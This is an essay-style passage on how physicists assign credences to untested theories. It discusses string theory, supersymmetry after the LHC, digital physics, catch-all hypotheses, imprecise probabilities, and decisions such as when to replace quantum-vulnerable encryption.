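Carlo Rovelli is a physicist who works on loop quantum gravity, the best-known rival to string theory as a quantum theory of gravity. He thinks that Dawid's approach loosens scientific standards. In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016), he accepts that scientists have always used such arguments to choose what to work on. Einstein, for example, trusted general relativity before anyone had observed the Sun bending light. But most people understand "confirmed" to mean that a theory is reliable, whereas philosophers use the word for any increase in credence. Rovelli says that some string theorists were happy to take advantage of this ambiguity.

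Dardashti and Hartmann answer the complaint about the word "confirmation" by distinguishing confirming a theory from accepting it. Evidence that raises a theory's credence from 0.01 to 0.05 confirms it, but nobody should accept a theory with a credence of 0.05.

It doesn't answer Rovelli's other objection, that any theory lacks alternatives if we make suitable assumptions. String theorists have called their theory the only game in town, and supporters of loop quantum gravity say the same about theirs, starting from different assumptions. In the proof, these assumptions are the theoretical requirements that an alternative has to meet. Someone might be only 50 per cent sure that the requirements are right, but 90 per cent sure of the theory if they are. If the theory can't be right without them, that person should be 45 per cent sure of it.

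Critics also worry that the resulting numbers are too high. In *String theory to the rescue* (2015), the string theorist Joseph Polchinski estimated a 94 per cent probability that there are many universes. He halved the probability of a single universe three times, from 50 per cent to 25, 12 and then 6, and considered each halving cautious. *Conceptual Challenges on the Road to the Multiverse* (2019) objects that his considerations are not independent. If two of the halvings had rested entirely on the same fact, for example, they should have counted as one, giving about 88 per cent. Polchinski did not consider the exact number important. Rovelli reports that Polchinski also gave string theory itself a probability of 98.5 per cent.

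*Conceptual Challenges on the Road to the Multiverse* gives an example of how purely theoretical reasoning can fail. In the 1970s, Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed that three of the four known forces were aspects of a single force, described by a mathematical structure called SU(5). The theory was elegant, extended the best physics of the time and had no equally attractive rival. Reasoning from theory alone would have made physicists almost certain of it. But the theory implied that protons decay, and by 1983 a detector that many physicists had expected to observe such decays had found none.

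A fair track record has to include such failures. Suppose someone starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely for theories of this kind. After s successes in n cases, this person should expect the next theory to succeed with probability (s + 1)/(n + 2). Three successes in three cases give a probability of 0.8, but adding two forgotten failures reduces it to about 0.57.

### Theories nobody has thought of

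The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of serious alternatives to their theories that the evidence of their time supported well. The search for Vulcan fits this pattern. Astronomers also tried to explain Mercury's motion by other unseen matter or a change to Newton's law, but nobody considered that mass might curve space and time, which is how Einstein explained it in 1915.

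Defenders of present theories often argue that they are far more successful than the ones physicists abandoned. Stanford replies that his argument is about scientists, not theories. In his view, today's theories may be better, but it is much less plausible that today's scientists are more imaginative than Newton or Maxwell. Other philosophers answer that communities can search for alternatives better than individuals can, and that scientific communities are now larger and better connected than ever.

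Stanford thinks scientists have become worse at finding radical alternatives. Until the nineteenth century, many scientists had private means and could pursue unpopular ideas. Professional scientists depend on their colleagues' opinions, and since the Second World War many have also had to persuade a panel of experts before they can start a project. In one survey of applicants to the US National Science Foundation, two-thirds agreed that the foundation was unlikely to fund risky exploratory research. Digital physics partly fits this account, since Zuse was an engineer and Fredkin a computer scientist. But 't Hooft was a leading professional physicist when he developed his theory.

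Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, replies to Stanford that the risk of having missed a rival varies with how a scientific community is organised and how long a theory has existed. This seems right, so before using the no-alternatives argument we can ask how many people looked for rivals, whether they could risk failing, and whether they tried to develop the rivals they found. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) argues that physicists should deliberately develop competing theories, partly because this would make non-empirical arguments more reliable. It also notes that cautious scientists usually claim only that a theory is the best available, which is a much weaker claim than saying it has no alternatives.

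### The catch-all hypothesis

Theories that nobody has conceived belong to the catch-all hypothesis, which is that none of the theories stated so far is right. We can give this hypothesis a credence, but it is hard to say how probable any piece of evidence would be if it were true, because it is a mixture of unknown theories in unknown proportions.

Suppose someone gives quantum mechanics a credence of 0.6, an automaton 0.1 and the catch-all 0.3. A new experiment then gives a result that was 90 per cent likely under quantum mechanics and 10 per cent likely under the automaton. The odds of quantum mechanics to the automaton rise from 6:1 to 54:1, however likely we assume the result was under the catch-all. But the new credence in quantum mechanics depends on that assumption.

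| Probability of the result under the catch-all | New credence in quantum mechanics | In the automaton | In the catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

So when we need a credence in one theory, rather than only the odds between two, we should often give a range. If someone later proposes a new theory, we should take its credence from the catch-all and leave the odds among the older theories unchanged.

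A poster on the forum LessWrong asked readers to work out credences for string theory, loop quantum gravity and other candidate theories of everything. The poster suggested 55 per cent for string theory with broken supersymmetry (in which the partner particles are heavier than the known ones), 1 to 5 per cent for loop quantum gravity, and the remaining 40 to 44 per cent for everything else. These numbers are coherent only if the poster also gives at least 55 per cent to supersymmetry existing in some form. One commenter supported string theory with a remark attributed to the physicist Edward Witten, that no theory with so many of the ingredients of reality had ever turned out to be unrelated to it. This argument relies on the track record of comparable theories, but it would be hard to find many of them.

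Another reply warned that people greatly underestimate how many models fit sparse data, and that choosing the most probable one tends to work badly. It gave the example of tossing a coin ten times when the chance of tails is 60 per cent. The most likely single sequence is ten tails, with a probability of about 0.6 per cent. Any particular sequence with six tails and four heads is about a fifth as likely, but there are 210 such sequences, so the chance of getting exactly six tails is about 25 per cent. Someone who predicted ten tails because it is the most likely sequence would almost always be wrong.

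The same can happen with theories. If continuum quantum mechanics had a credence of 0.3 and seven different finite theories had 0.1 each, continuum quantum mechanics would be the most probable theory, but the universe would probably be finite. To judge whether the universe is finite, we have to add up the credences of all the theories in which it is, including a share of the catch-all. Similarly, the asker's 55 per cent is for "string theory with broken supersymmetry", which covers an enormous number of possible models, so a high credence in the group wouldn't justify confidence in any one of them.

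### Supersymmetry before and after the LHC

Dawid and the physicist James Wells tested this way of reasoning on low-energy supersymmetry, the kind that experiments could establish below a certain energy. In *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024), they calculate how confident an optimist, a neutral physicist and a pessimist could have been in the theory before and after the LHC's results. Confidence here means confidence that the theory makes correct predictions up to that energy, not that it is the final truth.

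Dawid and Wells's main evidence for supersymmetry is indirect. Grand unified theories, of which SU(5) was the first, merge the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces at very high energies. The known particles fit neatly into the groups that such theories require. Extrapolated from measured values, the strengths of the three forces also become nearly equal at a single high energy, and the match is much closer if supersymmetry is right. Dawid and Wells put the probability of this match at about 1 if both supersymmetry and unification are right, 0.2 if only unification is right, and 0.001 without unification.

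They avoid an undefined catch-all by dividing it into parts. For each surprising fact, they include the hypothesis that some other theory, perhaps one nobody has thought of, explains it. This hypothesis predicts the fact by definition, so its likelihood is 1. The remaining uncertainty is how probable such an explanation was in advance, and the optimist and the neutral physicist differ mainly in the probability they assign to it.

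| | Optimist | Neutral | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting credence in supersymmetry | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Starting credence in unification | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Credence in an unconceived explanation, for each of the two facts | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Supersymmetry before the LHC | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Supersymmetry after the LHC | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.19 |

The small numbers in the third row matter a lot. The optimist gives supersymmetry and unification together a starting credence of 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. The optimist's credence that unconceived theories explain both the groups and the meeting of the forces is 0.0125², or about 0.00016, which is 32 times smaller. For the pessimist, the two numbers are 0.00125 and 0.0025, so unconceived explanations start out twice as probable.

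The data after 2010 had two opposite effects on the odds of supersymmetry, which nearly cancel for the pessimist. Dawid and Wells give the failure to find partner particles a probability of 0.5 under supersymmetry and 1 without it, which halves the odds. But the Higgs particle turned out to be fairly light, as supersymmetry requires. Dawid and Wells give a mass below 150 GeV a probability of 0.9 under supersymmetry, 0.3 under the Standard Model and 0.6 under unification without supersymmetry.

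The optimist loses more credence because of an argument about naturalness. The energy scale of the weak force is about 10¹⁶ times lower than the Planck energy, and light partner particles would have made this gap less surprising. The versions of supersymmetry that the LHC has not ruled out no longer make it less surprising. A neutral physicist who had always doubted this argument would have gone from 0.63 to 0.54, instead of from 0.69 to 0.54. In the 2025 version of the paper, Dawid and Wells again conclude that the LHC should have lowered an optimist's credence only moderately and left a pessimist's almost unchanged.

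Rovelli thinks that the LHC's failure to find supersymmetry should have lowered credence in string theory dramatically. How far it should fall depends on how strongly supersymmetry predicted that the LHC would find something. Dawid and Wells assign a probability of 0.5 to the LHC finding nothing if supersymmetry exists, because they divide credence equally between ordinary versions and "split" ones, whose heavier particles the LHC could easily have missed. Someone who had been 90 per cent sure that the LHC would find supersymmetry if it existed should use 0.1 instead, which gives final credences of about 0.24 for the optimist, 0.19 for the neutral physicist and 0.04 for the pessimist. Dawid and Wells chose their numbers after the results were known, so the model can't show that physicists' confidence was justified in 2009, only whether a set of opinions is consistent.

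Balázs and colleagues found a much larger drop, which is compatible with this result because they considered only a constrained version of supersymmetry. A search can nearly rule out the most specific version of a hypothesis without ruling out the broader hypothesis.

Dawid and Wells also conclude that the possibility of an unconceived explanation limits how much support any theory can gain by explaining a striking coincidence. Suppose a coincidence has a probability of only 10⁻¹⁶ unless something explains it, and there is a 1 per cent chance that an unconceived theory does. Predicting the coincidence can then raise a theory's odds against all its rivals together by a factor of at most 100. The factor would be almost the same if the unexplained coincidence had a probability of 10⁻⁴.

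This limits what digital physics could gain even from an automaton that implied the value of the fine-structure constant. The automaton's odds could rise by a factor of 8 million against a theory that took the constant from measurement. But if there were a 1 per cent chance that some unknown theory, perhaps a continuous one, implied the same value, its odds against all its rivals together would rise by a factor of at most 100.

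## Combining the parts into a credence, and what it is for

We can combine priors, likelihoods and the catch-all in one complete calculation for two imaginary people, a sceptic about digital physics and an enthusiast. The numbers are illustrative. Their starting credences already take account of existing evidence, such as the Bell tests and the gamma-ray observations.

They divide their credence among five hypotheses: continuum quantum mechanics, finite quantum theory, quantum theory with discrete amplitudes, a deterministic automaton at the Planck scale, and a catch-all for everything else. By discrete amplitudes we mean only Palmer's theory, with its limit of at most 1,000 qubits. The catch-all includes automata with larger cells, uncomputable laws, and amplitudes with much finer steps than Palmer's.

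### One calculation from start to finish

Suppose a quantum computer with 1,700 working logical qubits correctly factors a 2,048-bit number. The machine has more qubits than Palmer's theory allows, and more than 1,609, the highest threshold Katz and Kotler calculated for Planck-sized cells.

Each likelihood should be the probability that the computation succeeds, given that engineers have built the machine and tested its parts. Both continuum quantum mechanics and finite quantum theory imply that it should succeed, so we give each 0.9 and leave 0.1 for undetected faults. We give Palmer's theory and the automaton 0.01 each, in case Palmer has misjudged the limit or the cells have some computational shortcut. We give the catch-all 0.5, because nobody knows what an unknown theory would predict. As before, the chance that anyone builds the machine cancels out.

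Each person multiplies their credence in each hypothesis by its likelihood, then divides each product by the sum of the products. For the sceptic, the products are 0.315, 0.225, 0.0005, 0.0005 and 0.15, which add up to 0.691. The sceptic's new credence in continuum quantum mechanics is 0.315/0.691, or 0.456.

| Hypothesis | Likelihood | Sceptic before | Sceptic after | Enthusiast before | Enthusiast after |
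|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuum quantum mechanics | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.456 | 0.10 | 0.272 |
| Finite quantum theory | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.326 | 0.15 | 0.408 |
| Discrete amplitudes | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0007 | 0.25 | 0.008 |
| Planck-scale automaton | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0007 | 0.30 | 0.009 |
| Catch-all | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.217 | 0.20 | 0.303 |

The sceptic's credence in the two digital hypotheses together falls from 10 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, and the enthusiast's from 55 per cent to about 1.7 per cent. The enthusiast's odds of digital physics against continuum quantum mechanics are still 19 times the sceptic's, as they were before the experiment. But both now think digital physics very unlikely, so for most purposes the difference no longer matters.

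If the computation had failed, the sceptic and the enthusiast would have ended up slightly further apart than they started. Replacing each likelihood with 1 minus itself puts the sceptic's credence in the digital hypotheses at 32 per cent and the enthusiast's at 81 per cent.

The experiment doesn't change the odds between continuum quantum mechanics and finite quantum theory. Before and after it, the sceptic favours the continuum by 7 to 5 and the enthusiast favours the finite theory by 3 to 2. No quantum computer that anyone could build would change these odds. The experiment removes most of the disagreement about what it can test, and the remaining disagreement comes from the priors.

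The philosopher John Norton considers this a serious weakness of the method. In *Cosmic Confusions* (2010), he imagines a physical constant that could have any of infinitely many values. Knowing nothing about it, someone arbitrarily gives the 135th value a prior of 0.00095 and the 136th a prior of 0.00005. Evidence then rules out every other value. The person is now 95 per cent sure of the 135th, although no evidence favoured it over the 136th. Norton calls this "pure opinion masquerading as knowledge". The priors in our example are less arbitrary, because people can argue about simplicity and past successes in physics. But those arguments are too weak to settle whether 7 to 5 or 2 to 3 is right, so neither person should treat their ratio as a discovery.

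The likelihood most open to dispute is the automaton's, because a classical universe might need far fewer operations than Katz and Kotler assume. Changing only this likelihood gives:

| Probability of success under the automaton | Sceptic's credence in the two digital hypotheses | Enthusiast's credence in them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.08% | 0.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.14% | 1.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 3.6% | 32% |

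An enthusiast who thinks the cells have an even chance of imitating the machine would give digital physics almost a third of their credence. By contrast, changing only the catch-all's likelihood, from 0.1 to 0.9, lowers the enthusiast's result from 2.2 to 1.3 per cent. Studying whether classical computers can simulate quantum circuits quickly is therefore more likely to improve the answer than working out what unknown theories would predict.

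### Mistakes that the layout exposes

The likelihood of 0.01 applies to Palmer's theory, not to discrete amplitudes in general. Suppose the enthusiast's 0.25 had covered the whole family of discrete-amplitude theories, with 40 per cent of that 0.25 on versions whose steps are fine enough for 1,700 qubits. The family's likelihood would then be 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.01, or about 0.37, and the enthusiast would end with 23 per cent in the digital hypotheses instead of 1.7 per cent.

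Comparing a family with a single theory can also make the family look too strong. Someone who knows nothing about ten theories might give each 0.1. If nine are digital, digital physics gets 0.9, but only because its supporters have written more versions. Norton calls this the inductive disjunctive fallacy and finds it in the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's argument about why there is something rather than nothing. Van Inwagen argues that one possible world is empty and infinitely many are not, so if all are equally probable, the probability of nothing is zero. Norton thinks Bostrom makes the same mistake with simulated people in his simulation argument. One can avoid it by choosing a credence for the family first and then dividing it among the versions, so that inventing another version doesn't raise the total.

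Leaving out the catch-all makes people too confident in the remaining hypotheses. The sceptic would end up 99.8 per cent sure that either continuum quantum mechanics or finite quantum theory is right, instead of 78 per cent. The experiment is the same in both cases, so the extra confidence comes from assuming that physicists have already thought of the right theory.

People can also easily count the same evidence twice. The enthusiast's 0.30 for the automaton already allows for the Bell tests. If the enthusiast then multiplies by 1/20 because of those tests, the credence falls to about 0.02 without any new evidence. Anyone who uses a prior should be able to say which experiments it already reflects.

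The last mistake is to add up credences in claims that can be true together. For example, "each region has finitely many distinguishable states" and "the laws are computable" can both be true. *The principle of a finite density of information* (2023) explains why a quantum theory with finitely many distinguishable states can be computable even though its amplitudes vary continuously. The laws of quantum mechanics are linear, so once we know what a law does to each distinguishable state, we know what it does to every superposition of them. A finite table listing what the law does to each distinguishable state is therefore enough to compute the law, provided that a computer can calculate the numbers in the table.

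The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the limits on combined credences when we don't know how two claims are related. If someone has a credence of 0.6 in finite states and 0.7 in computable laws, their credence that both are true must be between 0.3 and 0.6, and their credence that at least one is true must be between 0.7 and 1.

### A number, a range or no opinion

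The sceptic would struggle to explain why the automaton gets 0.05 rather than 0.04 or 0.07. One could keep the single number anyway, replace it with a range, or suspend judgement.

The main argument for a single credence is about decisions. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines two bets offered one after the other. The bets could be about whether anyone will pass 1,700 logical qubits by 2040. Bet A loses $10 if somebody does and wins $15 if nobody does. Bet B wins $15 if somebody does and loses $10 if nobody does. Someone who accepts both gains $5 whatever happens.

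With a single credence p, bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars on average and bet B is worth 25p − 10. Bet A is attractive when p is below 0.6 and bet B when p is above 0.4, so everyone with a single credence accepts at least one. Someone with a range from 0.1 to 0.8 values bet A at between −$5 and $12.50 and bet B at between −$7.50 and $10. Neither bet is clearly good, so this person might refuse each in turn and miss the $5 that taking both would guarantee. They could avoid this by always using the middle of the range, 0.45, but Elga points out that the range would then serve no purpose.

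Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and that people with ranges can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some decision rules for ranges forbid refusing both bets, which Elga has since acknowledged. For example, a person who knows both bets are coming can choose a plan for the pair. Accepting both is better than refusing both under every credence in the range, so the plan to refuse both is ruled out. Elga's bets therefore seem to show that people with ranges need to plan ahead, but not that ranges are irrational. A 2026 forum post, also called *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, still agrees with Elga.

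The main argument against a single credence is that the evidence is often too vague to support one. In an example from Elga, a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems unjustified. Asking physicists would not supply an exact prior for our five hypotheses either. Gibney (2025), in *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?*, reported that a survey by the journal *Nature* found researchers still disagree widely about the reality behind the equations of quantum mechanics.

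A range of credences can show which questions the evidence has settled and which it has left open. Benétreau-Dupin represents near-ignorance about three possibilities with a committee of three, each of whom gives a credence of 0.9 to a different possibility and 0.05 to each of the other two. We can take these to be continuum quantum mechanics, finite quantum theory and the two digital hypotheses combined, leaving out the catch-all to keep the example small. After the 1,700-qubit computation, the committee's range for digital physics drops from 0.05–0.9 to 0.0006–0.09, but its range for the continuum is still wide, at 0.05–0.95.

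The most serious objection to ranges is that someone completely ignorant, whose range is 0 to 1, can never learn anything. Evidence can't change a credence of 0 or 1, and every value in between stays in the range because some starting credence leads to it. For example, after evidence of 90 to 1 against digital physics, a starting credence of 0.989 becomes 0.5. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, treats this as a problem for the view that a range should include every credence compatible with the evidence.

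The usual solution is to leave out the extremes, as Benétreau-Dupin does, but then the ends of the range are arbitrary too. If the most enthusiastic member of the committee had started at 0.99 instead of 0.9, the top of the range for digital physics would have been 0.52 instead of 0.09. Reporting a range is therefore more honest than reporting a single number only if somebody could defend the opinions that set its ends.

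Evidence can even widen a range of credences. Suppose an oracle knows whether the universe is a finite computation. It writes the true answer on the heads side of a fair coin and the false answer on the tails side, hides which side is heads, and tosses the coin. "Yes" lands face up. The coin has landed heads if and only if "yes" is the true answer, so our credence in heads should now equal our credence that the universe is a finite computation. If that was a range from 0.05 to 0.9, our credence in heads has gone from exactly 1/2 to that same range. This is odd, but each member of the committee has reasoned correctly. They now disagree about whether the coin landed heads because they disagree about whether the universe is a finite computation.

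Suspending judgement is different from having no opinion. Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, argues that someone suspends judgement about a question exactly when they are inquiring into it, meaning that they still want an answer and watch for information that might help. A person who has never heard of digital physics has no belief about it, but isn't suspending judgement. On this view, a physicist who gives up on choosing between continuum quantum mechanics and finite quantum theory stops suspending judgement and simply lacks a belief.

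The best reason to suspend judgement is that choosing a number may commit us to an opinion we didn't intend. Suppose we know only that space has cells between 1 and 4 Planck lengths wide. If we spread our credence evenly over the widths, the chance that the cells are narrower than 2 Planck lengths is 1/3. Spreading it evenly over the number of cells per Planck length, which runs from 1/4 to 1, is meant to express the same ignorance, but it makes the chance 2/3.

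Norton would give the same neutral value to every claim that the evidence leaves completely open, and joining these claims with "or" doesn't increase that value. If two theories start with this value and both imply the evidence, they remain equally supported. This avoids turning an arbitrary ratio of prior probabilities into a conclusion. But Norton admits that no complete logic covers both neutral and unfavourable evidence, and we would need one for a case like ours, where an experiment counts against some of the theories.

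The main argument against suspending judgement is that people still have to act. Someone who suspends judgement about whether quantum computers have a limit must still decide whether to replace encryption that a large quantum computer could break. A single credence is most useful where a decision depends on it or an experiment can correct it. A wide range or suspended judgement is more reasonable for the choice between continuum quantum mechanics and finite quantum theory, where at present no decision depends on the credence and no experiment can correct it.

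### Choosing what to research

A physicist deciding what to work on need not choose the most probable theory, because a theory can be worth pursuing without being worth accepting. Fischer traces this distinction to Laudan in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*. Virmajoki (2023) explains that a new line of research has to be judged by its potential, because it has few actual successes to assess. *Rationally warranted promise* proposes weighing an idea's prospects of fitting the evidence, explaining things and cohering with other knowledge.

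Suppose the sceptic can spend five years on one of two projects. The first is a search for an experiment that could distinguish continuum quantum mechanics from finite quantum theory, with a 0.1 per cent chance of a clear result. The second is a test of Palmer's theory on quantum computers with a few hundred logical qubits, with a 50 per cent chance of a clear result. The sceptic gives the first two theories a combined credence of 0.60, and Palmer's only 0.05. The second project is still the better choice because it is 500 times more likely to produce a clear result, even though that result would probably be that Palmer is wrong.

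Whether Palmer's theory is true also matters, since confirming it would be a far greater discovery than refuting it. But the enthusiast's credence in the theory is only five times the sceptic's, much less than the factor of 500. The two could therefore disagree strongly about the theory and still choose the same project.

The resources a test takes up can matter as much as the chance of progress. Companies are building large quantum computers for commercial reasons, so physicists can test Palmer's theory on them relatively cheaply. A particle collider, Fischer's example, can fix a field's research plans for decades, so physicists need to expect much more progress from one before building it.

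### Whether to delay new encryption

After Palmer's paper appeared in March 2026, some companies began citing it as a reason to postpone replacing encryption that quantum computers might break. Ivezic (2026), in *The 1,000-Qubit Ceiling That Probably Isn't*, argues against waiting. Ivezic runs a consulting firm that helps organisations prepare for quantum computers and so has a financial interest in the answer, but readers can check most of the argument without trusting Ivezic.

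Attackers can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later, so medical records that must stay private until 2045 are at risk from a machine built in 2040. Replacing encryption also takes years. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has recommended phasing out the vulnerable methods after 2030 and disallowing them after 2035.

Ivezic adds that even a limit of 1,000 qubits might not give much protection. A 2025 design for breaking 2,048-bit encryption needs 1,399 logical qubits, and a 2026 design for breaking a widely used elliptic-curve method needs 1,193 (Ivezic also gives 1,098). Both numbers could fall further. This part of the argument is weaker, because Palmer's limits for real machines are well below 1,000. If he is right, the encryption has a much larger margin of safety.

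The stronger reason not to wait is that the possible loss is large compared with the saving. Suppose a hospital would save $1 million by delaying and lose $50 million if someone decrypted its records. Assuming no ceiling on quantum computers, it estimates a 30 per cent chance that an attacker will have a suitable machine while the records still matter, which makes the expected loss $15 million. Even if it shared the enthusiast's credence of 0.55 in the two digital hypotheses, and assumed that either, if true, would protect the records completely, the expected loss would still be $6.75 million.

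Delaying would make sense only if the hospital's credence in a ceiling were above 0.93. It doesn't need an exact figure, because every credence from 0 to 0.93 leads to the same decision. The type of data matters more. For records that lose their value within a few years, the chance of an attack before then might be 1 per cent. In that case the expected loss would be at most $0.5 million, and delaying would make sense with or without a ceiling.

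Waiting for better evidence would not help the hospital much either, because the 1,700-qubit computation that would nearly eliminate Palmer's theory would also break 2,048-bit encryption. By the time the hospital learned that there was no ceiling, a machine that could read its records would already exist.

### Acting in a universe that may be infinite

If the universe contains infinitely many happy people, its total happiness is infinite, and saving one more life leaves the total infinite. If it also contains infinitely many unhappy people, the total is undefined. The rule of maximising the expected total therefore stops working, and lowering our credence in an infinite universe doesn't fix it, because 0.001 times infinity is still infinity.

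Only a credence of zero would avoid the problem. Our instruments would give only finite readings even in an infinite universe, so those readings are no evidence against one. Some people still set their credence to zero on the grounds that no instrument can measure an infinite quantity. Norton reports hearing a bad argument for the other side, that space is almost certainly infinite because infinite universes contain infinitely more observers and we could be any of them. He considers this another case of the inductive disjunctive fallacy.

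The 1,700-qubit computation would hardly help, because it tests what happens inside a region and not how many regions there are.

A better decision rule is to compare the differences our actions make instead of comparing totals. Suppose one action improves one person's life by 2 units, another improves three people's lives by 1 unit each, and everything else stays the same. The second action is better by 1 unit, however many other people exist, so we don't need a credence about the size of the universe to make choices like this.

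The rule can fail if an action has effects that never end. If it helps one person by 1 unit, harms the next by 1, helps the next, and so on, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever. If we instead count two helped people for every harmed one, the total grows without limit, although the people and the effects are the same. To choose between such actions, we would have to decide whether the order of counting matters morally, and we could not learn that from the size of the universe.
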